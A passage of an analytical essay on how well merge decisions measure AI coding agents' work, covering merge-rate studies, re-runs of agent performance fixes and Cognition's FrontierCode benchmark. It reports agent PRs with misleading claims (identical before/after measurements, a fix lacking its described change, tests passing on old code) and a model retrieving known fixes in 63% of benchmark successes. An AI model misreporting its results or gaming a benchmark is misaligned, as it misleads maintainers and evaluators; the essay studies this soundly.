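Some kinds of work are easier to get merged. Ehsani and colleagues report that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation PRs but 55% of those meant to improve speed or resource use. A maintainer can check a documentation change by reading it, and a mistake rarely breaks anything. These improvements to speed or resource use are harder to judge from the code alone, and a merge doesn't prove that the program became faster.

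Imagine two agents that both match these rates exactly. Agent A submits 90% documentation and 10% performance work, and agent B does the reverse:

- Agent A: 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 55% = 81%
- Agent B: 0.1 × 84% + 0.9 × 55% = 58%

The agents are equally good at both tasks, and the 23-point gap comes entirely from what people asked them to do.

The difference between tasks is not just a side effect of Codex having written most of the documentation PRs. Rahman and colleagues' figures show it within individual agents. Documentation beats performance by 24 points for Codex, 28 for Cursor, 34 for Copilot and 36 for Devin. (Claude Code has only three performance PRs, too few to compare.)

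Task mix doesn't explain why Codex's merge rate is so much higher than Copilot's. Bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's PRs and 20% of Codex's, but if Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still be about 43%. The same calculation for Codex, using Copilot's mix, leaves its rate at about 83%.

This calculation corrects only for differences that the task labels capture. A language model assigned the labels. They are broad, so a "feature" can be a single new option or a whole subsystem. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged PRs tended to be larger, so one agent may still have received harder work than another under the same label.

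### How the choice of projects changes the ranking

Some projects merge PRs more readily than others. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh tried to account for this in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (July 2026), using a statistical model that gives each project its own baseline and so compares an agent's PRs with what the same project usually merges. They collected 9,428 agent PRs from 489 popular Python projects, up to November 20, 2025, and left out PRs that were still open.

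| Agent | PRs | Merged | Merge rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Codex leads on the raw counts, but Claude Code leads after the adjustment, probably because many Codex PRs went to projects that merge nearly everything, where one more merge is little evidence of how good the agent is. Claude Code's lead is also weak evidence, because it rests on 219 PRs and the difference from Codex is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The adjusted rates are predictions for an average project, so the change from 90.0% to 73.5% doesn't directly measure how much Codex benefited from lenient projects.

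Copilot's raw acceptance rate is 69.4% in this newer sample and 43.0% in the AIDev subset. The newer sample covers one programming language and a later period, and excludes open PRs. Any of these differences could have raised the rate, and a reader who saw only one of the two numbers would judge Copilot very differently depending on which one it was.

Projects merged about 85% of the human PRs in this sample. Codex's raw rate is higher and the other agents' rates are lower, but the human PRs came from a different mix of people and tasks.

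### Whether gatekeepers judge the submitter

On GitHub, a maintainer who evaluates a PR can see who sent it and how that person is connected to the project. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) contrasts open source's reputation as a meritocracy where only the code counts with research that describes a complex social structure.

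Merge rates vary widely with the submitter's standing in the project. Terrell and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, analysed about three million PRs from 2010 to 2015. Among outsiders, people without special rights in the project, the merge rate was 60.7% for men and 62.1% for women. Their totals imply a rate of about 86% for insiders. Insiders also know the code and what its maintainers want, so trust explains only part of the gap of about 25 points.

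Gender allows a sharper test of bias because some profiles reveal it and others don't. Overall, projects merged 78.7% of women's PRs and 74.6% of men's. But among outsiders, women with an identifiable gender had a merge rate 12.0% lower than women without one, while the drop for men was 3.8%. Matching PRs on other characteristics, such as size, made the differences smaller. After matching, the merge rate was 1.2% higher for men than for women when gender was identifiable, and there was no significant difference when it was hidden. This is evidence of a modest bias, although people with anonymous profiles may also differ from others in ways the matching missed.

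Li and colleagues summarise earlier research in which maintainers accepted bots' PRs less often than people's and responded to them more slowly, especially when the PRs updated outside software that a project relies on. The studies they cite link this to limited trust and to maintainers' fatigue with constant notifications. Those older bots made narrow, repetitive changes, often in large numbers, so maintainers may have had good reason to ignore them. To isolate the effect of prejudice against bots, a researcher would have to submit the same patch under a bot's name and a person's.

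In AIDev, the two agents that use bot accounts, Copilot and Devin, have the lowest merge rates. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues find the same pattern in their adjusted rates but not in their raw rates. Distrust of bots, differences in quality, and developers discarding the other agents' bad attempts before opening a PR could each produce this pattern. Five agents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

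### PRs that maintainers flag as AI slop

"AI slop" is a dismissive term for low-value material that people generate quickly and in bulk. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for PRs whose title or label used this or a similar term. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level through July. The count excludes slop PRs that maintainers described in other words or closed without a label.

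Projects merged only 11 of these PRs, and half of the unmerged ones closed within about six hours. The low merge rate is unsurprising in a sample of PRs that somebody had already condemned. The reasons for flagging or closing them are more informative:

- The largest group, 439 PRs, got no reason at all. Raskin and colleagues write that this was true of most PRs, but their own count puts it at about a quarter. Two projects, the machine-learning library transformers and the command-line toolkit click, account for 339 of the 439.
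- In 171 cases, a maintainer or a bot gave no reason except that the PR looked AI-written.
- Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases and the author's profile in 82, for example a new account that had opened many PRs in a short time.
- Other reasons concerned the work itself. Maintainers named 76 duplicates, 67 PRs without enough evidence of testing, 64 fixes that didn't solve the problem and 42 failed builds.

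Nobody has checked how many of these were false rejections. PR authors protested in only 4.1% of cases, which could mean the maintainers were right or that the authors had little invested in the work. Only 13.9% had disclosed their use of AI from the start, so maintainers often had to infer it. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced people may have written some of the flagged PRs.

### Whether origin is fair evidence

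Maintainers can reply that they don't have time to read everything, and that knowing a PR's origin helps them decide what to read. Writing a PR used to take real effort, which discouraged careless contributions. According to Treude and Baltes, the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, argue that coding agents have removed this deterrent.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the ordinary PRs from strangers are worth merging but only a tenth of those that look AI-written are, and that each PR takes half an hour to review. The maintainer then spends one hour per useful change on the first group and five hours on the second. Skipping the second group is sensible, even though it means losing some good work.

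The argument depends on how much the two groups differ, and that difference may be shrinking. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the PRs it receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. When most PRs involve AI, knowing that a PR does no longer helps much in telling good PRs from bad ones. AI tools can also reduce the work of reviewing, and de Icaza runs two of them on each PR before reading it.

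De Icaza also had a fix rejected under the AI rules of Godot, a game engine. His team had tested the small correction in production, and he disclosed that AI had been involved when he submitted it. He thinks such rules punish people for being honest and keep good fixes in private copies of the code. He would rather ask whether contributors understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it. But he sympathises with Godot's wish to protect its volunteers, and concedes that his kind of reviewing is hard to scale. Conferences and journals face a similar choice over papers written with AI.

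Rejecting PRs because of their origin, even under a fair rule, makes merge decisions a poor measure of AI success. A PR that a maintainer closes unread because of its origin looks the same in a dataset as one that a maintainer read and found faulty. METR's correction can't help in a project that refuses all AI-written code, because maintainers there accept none of the good AI patches, so their sensitivity is zero.

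Hidden AI use also affects the human side of the comparison. Farrag's human group, for example, consists of PRs from user accounts with no detectable signs of AI, so it includes any AI-written PRs without such signs.

### How the record is changing

Some projects have stopped taking PRs from outsiders. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays published between October 2025 and October 2026, and found that the response projects most often reported was restricting outside contributions. We can't tell from the review how common these restrictions are, because 22 of the 50 documents came from companies selling related tools. Ghostty automatically closes PRs from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code. GitHub now lets any project limit the number of open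 PRs from outsiders or switch PRs off.

A project that disables PRs is missing from every later sample of new PRs. If the projects with the most bad AI-written PRs disable PRs first, merge rates among the remaining projects will rise even if the agents don't improve.

Partial restrictions also distort the figures. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue, a framework for building AI agents, automatically closes every outside PR and turns it into an issue or a discussion. If the maintainers then have their own agents make the same change, GitHub records one rejected PR and one merged PR for a single idea. Vercel, which makes the AI SDK toolkit, says its own agents wrote 25% to 35% of the PRs it merged within four weeks of their introduction. Its maintainers configured those agents and trust them more than they trust strangers' agents.

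Reviews are also becoming harder for researchers to see. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool called Delta that lets developers write, review and merge changes in a conversation with an agent. By September 16, 2026, 33 people had added 570 changes to Delta's own code this way, without opening PRs. In other projects a PR may still exist, but if the review took place in an agent conversation, the PR has no comments and a researcher would count it as unreviewed.

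Trends in PRs merged without review are hard to interpret. Faros AI, a developer analytics company, compared organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use and reported a 31.3% rise in such merges. Treude and Baltes note that a figure like this could keep rising even if developers reviewed every change, as long as they did so outside the PR. Some of the Codex PRs without comments in AIDev may be early examples of such outside review, since a developer could have checked the code before opening the PR.

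The Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM ask contributors to tag AI-assisted changes in the commit message, so the tag stays in the project's history, outside the PR. But GitHub's API gives only a project's current PR settings, not the date they changed. To find out whether a jump in merge rates followed a new model or a new restriction, a researcher has to work out when the settings changed from old policy files and announcements.

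## Whether merged changes did what they claimed

Merge records show which changes a project accepted, but not whether those changes worked. Anyone can check a performance fix, which aims to make a program faster or reduce its memory use, directly by running the program before and after the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fixes by coding agents this way, including some that projects had rejected.

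### How Qi and colleagues selected the fixes

The researchers started with 71,677 PRs from a later version of AIDev, which runs to October 24, 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules. A text filter found 7,660 PRs that seemed to describe performance fixes, and language models narrowed these to 1,613. Two of the researchers then coded each PR independently, agreeing closely on which ones qualified (kappa 0.91), and a third settled their disagreements. This left 1,262 fixes from 582 projects. The text filter had probably missed about a tenth of all performance fixes.

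Projects had merged 625 of these fixes, or 57% of those that were no longer open. Another 480 had been closed without being merged. Devin closed 37 of its own PRs under an inactivity rule, so not all 480 were refusals. Few maintainers discussed whether a fix made the program faster. Nobody stated a reason in 61% of the rejections, and someone asked for a measurement in only 3%.

A merged change can fail to do what it claims. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming in on a sound would not recompute it. The new code compares the current audio with a stored copy but never saves that copy, so the program still recomputes the data from decoded audio every time. The bug doesn't cause a crash or show the user an error.

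### Re-running merged fixes

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the 216 merged fixes that had changed a test file. They chose fixes they could build with the tools they had and run without a network, graphics processor or database. For each fix, they ran the same operation on the old and new code at three workload sizes, 12 times per version at each size. They judged the fix by its results at the largest size. A fix met their delivery criterion if it reduced median resource use by at least 5% and the difference was statistically significant. If the pull request had promised a specific gain, the margin of error around the measured gain also had to reach that number.

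Eighteen fixes met the criterion, three brought a smaller gain than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Most of the 18 had no specific promised gain, so a 5% gain was enough to meet the criterion. Of the ten fixes with a specific promised gain, only four reached it.

The verdict on a merged change can also depend on the workload. A fix to java-util, a Java library, replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. With the four keys in the pull request's test, the new code was 9% slower, but with 600 keys it was 4.8 times as fast.

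Qi and colleagues then generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the two versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behaviour that the PR description did not mention and its tests did not cover. The java-util search, for example, could miss a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. In another project, a fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

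The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 fixes delivered their gain without such a side effect. Based on the totals, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 16.

Of the 28 fixes where the PR's tests would run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests could not show that the fix had improved anything. In a PR to the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds.

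### Re-running rejected fixes

The researchers drew 30 rejected fixes whose PRs reported a measurement. Seven would not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. An AI agent ran the other 23 without being told whether the project had accepted them. Where it could, it used the workload named in the PR or a test from the fix, but for 16 it had to construct a workload itself. It ran each version three times.

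A claim counted as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half of the claimed one. For a claimed doubling of speed, the program had to run at least 1.5 times as fast. If the PR included no number, the threshold was a 1.2-fold improvement.

Six claims held up, four held up partly and 13 failed. Of those 13 fixes, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change described in its pull request. In an add-on for the 3D program Blender, a fix made one benchmark 57 times slower. The pull request's "before" and "after" measurements had both come from the same version of the code.

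Some of the faster programs were also wrong. A fix to browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate web pages, was 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

### Why these results are not error rates

Twelve merged fixes (40%) fell short, and six rejected fixes (26%) held up. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups, which they selected and judged differently, so these percentages can't be treated as comparable rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

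| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Changed a test file and could run in isolation | Reported a measurement |
| Fixes re-run | 30 | 23 |
| Runs per version | 12 at each of three workload sizes | 3 at one workload |
| Standard for success | At least 5% better, and as good as any number promised | At least half the promised gain |
| Met the standard | 18 | 6 |
| Improved, but by too little | 3 | 4 |
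| No improvement | 9 | 13 |

A fix that promised a 2x speedup but clearly achieved only 1.6x would count as a success among the rejected fixes and as falling short among the merged ones. The failure rate for merged fixes may also be too high, because small, self-contained fixes were the easiest to re-run and their gains disappear most easily. For the rejected fixes, the agent-built workloads may have missed the conditions in which a fix helps.

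Both samples are also small. Even if they had been random, 18 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%, and 6 out of 23 with a true rate from about 13% to 46%.

A change can do what it claimed and still not be work that the project should have accepted. In the project Thoth, Copilot postponed some slow loading steps and reported that start-up time had fallen from about 170 to 13 milliseconds. The maintainer replied that every session would need those steps anyway, so the fix only moved the delay, and the PR was closed. That refusal was reasonable even if the measurement was correct. A maintainer could also reasonably merge a fix that brings no speed-up if it makes the code simpler.

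The re-runs show that a merge is weak evidence that a performance claim is true. To compare the two sides, researchers would need to take random samples of both and test them all under the same protocol.

### What predicted acceptance

A project's history with agents predicted its decision better than anything Qi and colleagues coded about the fix. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent PRs accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The agent's own record in the project also mattered:

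| Earlier PRs by the same agent in the project | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Fixes that included tests or measurements were not accepted more often. Projects accepted 55% of fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't. Measurements appeared in 20% of rejected fixes and 15% of merged ones, probably because of which agents tend to include them.

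This doesn't prove that maintainers judge by reputation. Many developers merge their own agent's work, so a high earlier merge rate may just mean that the developer accepts nearly everything the agent writes. Some projects may also give agents clearer instructions or easier tasks, and so get better code.

The quality of the fix also seems to matter in ways the coding missed. Qi and colleagues showed an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes without revealing which had been merged. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The judge preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added unnecessary machinery. Merged fixes also deleted more old code relative to what they added, even when compared with rejected fixes by the same agent in the same project. But the judge may have seen some of these public PRs in training, and some merged fixes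 may have improved during review.

In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, a bot called Devin opened a PR to delete two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion, got approval in seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that. Because both PRs made the same change, the code can't be the reason only one was merged. The human developer may have been better placed to get a colleague's attention. Much the same happened to two other Devin fixes in the project.

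### Agent and human performance PRs

The gap between agents and humans also appears in a larger and more recent sample. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance PRs by agents with 1,130 by humans, submitted between December 2024 and June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' PRs and 73.3% of the humans'. Both groups came from the same set of 2,807 projects. The researchers matched them by week but not by individual project or difficulty, and counted PRs that were still open as unmerged.

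Human contributors supported their claims with benchmarks more often than agents did (57.2% against 46.1%), although this difference had disappeared by the end of the period. Among PRs that described some form of validation, only about half in each group reported a performance figure. Maintainers who merged human PRs therefore often had no better evidence of a speed-up than those who merged agents' PRs.

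Part of the gap may come from who is able to merge. Qi and colleagues examined all kinds of PRs, not just performance fixes, in five projects from the first half of 2025, when almost all the agent PRs came from Devin. The projects merged 41% of the agent PRs and 80% of the human ones. Once someone other than the author had approved a PR, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. But projects also merged 61% of the human PRs without such approval, and the author usually did the merging. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

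### Follow-up fixes after a merge

Re-running code is slow, so other researchers track what happens to code after it is merged. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent PRs from December 2024 to July 2025 in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They looked for a later PR that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. An AI judge then decided whether the later PR repaired the original change or only touched the same code. A human checked samples of the judge's positive verdicts and found 90% correct for both agent and human PRs.

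Of the 4,505 agent PRs with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. The comparison with humans used a shorter period that both groups covered. In that period, verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent PRs (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human PRs (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The evidence that agent PRs carry a higher risk is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The absolute difference is just over one PR in a hundred.

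Despite the low rates, some of the other 96% of agent PRs may have been incorrect. The method misses repairs that took longer than 30 days or changed only other files, as well as faults that nobody has noticed. The broken cache in wavesurfer.js, for example, could go unnoticed for years.

A follow-up fix may also reflect how a developer works. For 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent PRs, the same agent opened both the original PR and the fix. A developer who merges a rough version quickly and has the agent correct it the next day will produce more follow-up fixes than one who makes the same corrections before merging, though the final code may be equally good.

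### Code quality after a merge

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. They used SonarQube, which checks code for likely faults and poor style. They conclude that a merge does not reliably reflect code quality.

Their figures support a milder conclusion. SonarQube found new issues in 190 of the PRs, or about 16%. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,190 issues were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complex functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Only 48 were bugs, though some were serious, such as calling a function with the wrong number of arguments. The share of PRs with new issues ranged from 13% for Codex to 53% for Claude Code, but Claude Code had only 15 PRs. Most differences between agents disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change.

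The study also included no human-written PRs and no rejected PRs, so it shows that maintainers accept some flawed code, but not whether they accept more of it from agents than from humans, or whether the code they reject is worse than the code they accept.

### Later outcomes as a stronger standard

Later outcomes are a stronger standard than the merge in one important way, because they reflect experience the maintainer didn't have when deciding. A revert, which undoes a merged change, is the closest thing to a maintainer withdrawing acceptance. But reverts can be hard to count. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) identifies them from the wording of later changes, which would miss cases where a maintainer removes the code without calling it a revert.

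Counting every later change gives more data, but it includes many changes unrelated to faults. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts, was 46% higher for agents' lines. Agent code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more PRs without review. This suggests that review catches real problems, although projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

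Such results depend heavily on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's approach to other data. When they identified corrective changes mainly by keywords, the rate of such changes was 32% lower for agent code than for human code. When they used language models to classify the changes, the rate was 37% higher for agent code. Neither difference was statistically significant.

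Estimates of how long code lasts before someone changes it were similarly unstable. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code. But one decision can replace hundreds of lines at once, and a single PR contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. After the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three of the 22 analyses still showed the difference, about as many as chance would produce. For the other agents, mainly Copilot, the evidence that their code lasts longer than human code was more consistent.

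Even a reliable measure of survival would partly reflect how much people use and inspect the code, rather than its quality. A bug in a popular feature may be fixed within days while a worse one survives in a feature nobody uses. Comparing code within the same project reduces this problem, but agents and humans may still work on different parts of the project. Maintainers who distrust agents may also examine agent-written code more closely and find more to correct.

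Delay is the other main drawback. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues published their results in September 2026, more than a year after the last PR they followed, and developers were using newer models by then.

Later outcomes also exist only for merged code, so they can reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. To find a false rejection, someone has to run the rejected code or resubmit it, as the human developer in effect did at crewAI.

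## FrontierCode: maintainers' standards written into a grader

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, announced on June 8, 2026. Cognition asked maintainers to write down in advance what they would accept, and a grader applies those standards to each patch. Cognition can therefore score a new model without paying maintainers to read every patch, as METR had to, or waiting months for follow-up fixes and reverts to appear.

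The name FrontierCode alludes to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems of which leading models solved fewer than 2% in November 2024. METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests was part of the project's background, according to Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), which comes from a newsletter whose writers were involved in the project.

### From a maintainer's judgment to a rubric

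More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, drawing on 36 projects they maintain. Each task took more than 40 hours to write. Some tasks combine several past PRs and others began as freeform requests, whereas SWE-bench built each task from a single PR.

The agent gets a short description of the change, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition kept them short so that the agent would have to infer what the maintainer means from the code, as a human contributor would.

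The maintainer also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the patch. The criteria cover six areas:

| Area | What the maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything that worked before? | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
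| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it pass the project's build and style checks? | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Checks which files changed, by how much and where |
| Code quality | Does the code follow the project's conventions, and can others read it? | Asks an AI judge to compare the patch with a written criterion |

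The maintainers in METR's study had to ignore missing tests and review code without their projects' style checks, so FrontierCode is closer to a full review in both respects.

### Blocking criteria and the score

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a requirement the maintainer would insist on before merging. The most obvious is that the patch has to work, but blockers can also include speed or a limit on the size of the change. Non-blockers include qualities like readability, which might not prevent a merge.

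A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is then the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, using weights the maintainer chose. If it misses any blocker, it scores zero.

Suppose the blockers in a task carry 6 of 10 points. A patch that meets all of them and earns half of the remaining points scores 80%. Missing even one small blocker reduces the score to zero, the same as for a patch that doesn't compile, even if the patch meets every other criterion. If two of an agent's five attempts score 80% and the other three miss a blocker, its pass rate is 40% and its average score is 32%.

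The pass rate is closer to an acceptance rate than the score is, but Cognition's headline figures are scores. A score can't be higher than the pass rate and is usually lower, so a score of 34% means that at least 34% of the patches passed.

### Checks beyond ordinary tests

Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that pass even without the agent's change. Qi and colleagues found that the tests in merged performance fixes often passed on the old code too. The check is less reliable at catching weak tests, because a test can fail on the old code for a trivial reason. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, even if the test never checks the result.

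The scope check limits what the agent may change. A maintainer can list files that the agent may or may not touch, cap the number of changed lines, or have a language model confirm that an edit stays within a particular function. This addresses a common complaint that coding agents rewrite code nobody asked them to change. However, a fixed limit can also reject a sensible solution that needs to change more than the maintainer expected.

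The third technique addresses unfair tests such as the pylint one, which relied on a function name that wasn't in the description. Lu and colleagues built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests so they match the names and wording in the agent's patch. The model can also edit the application code. The adapted tests then run as usual.

This should prevent many false rejections, but the model has to identify which differences are superficial. A different function name clearly is, but a missing space in the output might be harmless or might break another program that reads the output. If the model adapts too much, it hides a real bug. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for the tool.

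### The LOG_WARNING example

One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The maintainer wants all of them to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which should add the prefix "warning:" and send the text to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It should do this whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

Some warnings run over several lines. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function, which in simplified form looks like this:

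```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's output could tell them apart. But the second version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to standard error. If a developer later redirects warnings to a log file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

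There are good reasons to object to the patch. The task was meant to put warnings in one place, and the patch only partly does this because it leaves half of each long message elsewhere. According to the description, the function was also supposed to handle every warning message.

It is less clear that most maintainers would refuse to merge the patch. Users would see no difference, and the correction takes a minute. Many maintainers would probably leave a comment and merge the patch once the contributor had fixed it, or fix it themselves. The patch might well have succeeded under METR's looser standard of 80% progress. FrontierCode gives the agent no chance to respond to a comment, so a mistake that is quick to correct lowers the score as much as a failure to understand the task.

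Lu and colleagues don't report what other maintainers thought of this blocker. Andrew He, who reviewed the models' work on the task for the announcement, is an engineer at Cognition. The example shows that the grader can detect design faults that tests miss, but also how much a score can depend on one person's view of what is serious.

### How Cognition checks the rubrics

A rubric can pass bad patches or fail good ones, and quality control checks for both errors. The task's author first tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. If either succeeds, the author tightens the criteria.

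The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If the grader rejects it, the rubric is too rigid. This step would probably have exposed the scikit-learn test that required a warning's exact wording.

The author also writes four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to test whether the scores make sense between the extremes. Two patches can both work while one is clearly better, and a useful rubric should rank them correctly.

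An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review each task, and most tasks go back for revision at least once. The researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

These graders were checked far more carefully than SWE-bench's tests, but nearly all of the checks test whether the grader does what its author intended. An author who considers a certain style essential will write calibration solutions that reflect that belief, and the grader will pass every check. The researchers' own attempts come closest to an outside opinion, but Lu and colleagues don't say how often those attempts passed.

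Human screening can also miss faults, as it did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Results in June 2026

Cognition ran each model five times on every task at each available reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. It reported each model's average score at the setting where that model did best. This slightly inflates the scores, especially for models with more settings, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

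The benchmark has three nested subsets: Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), Main (the 100 hardest, including Diamond) and Extended (all 150). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37%. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

Because the subsets overlap, the figures hide how much the results vary with difficulty. Subtracting one subset from the next gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark:

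| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

(The lower two rows would be slightly off if a model's best reasoning effort differed between subsets.)

On the easiest third of the tasks, Opus 4.8 already met most of the maintainers' standards in June, and an open model came close. Cognition's headline figure of 13.4% covers only the hardest third. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they ranked them by how badly models did, the Diamond scores are low partly because those tasks were chosen for their low scores.

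Diamond's small size also makes its scores imprecise. With 50 tasks and an average of 13.4%, the standard error could be as large as 4.8 percentage points. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.1 points. Because the models attempted the same tasks, the comparison is more precise than one based on two separate samples, but Lu and colleagues give no margins of error.

### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Cognition revised the benchmark over the summer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version gives zero to any run in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but still allows ordinary internet use. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Keeping FrontierCode's tasks private doesn't remove this risk, because the projects and their histories are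 public.

On October 27, 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from 55% more repositories. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The table compares these scores with the same models' scores on the Main subset of version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
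|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The eight models' scores were within 11 points of each other on the old version and span 28 points on version 2.0. The new version therefore separates the models better, but the wider spread doesn't show that it separates them by how mergeable their code is.

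These figures cannot be compared with the June scores to measure progress, because the models, tasks and rules all changed. The drop in the table also does not mean that the models became worse.

Tasks in version 2.0 also have 43% more blockers, and a patch must meet them all, so each additional blocker makes the grader more likely to reject good work. If each blocker wrongly failed a good patch 2% of the time, independently of the others, the grader would reject 18% of good patches with 10 blockers and 25% with 14. Extra blockers also make false acceptances rarer, because a bad patch must meet every blocker too. In the terms used for METR's maintainers, extra blockers raise the grader's specificity and lower its sensitivity. Neither figure is known for FrontierCode, so its scores can't be corrected as METR corrected its own.

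### Requirements the description leaves out

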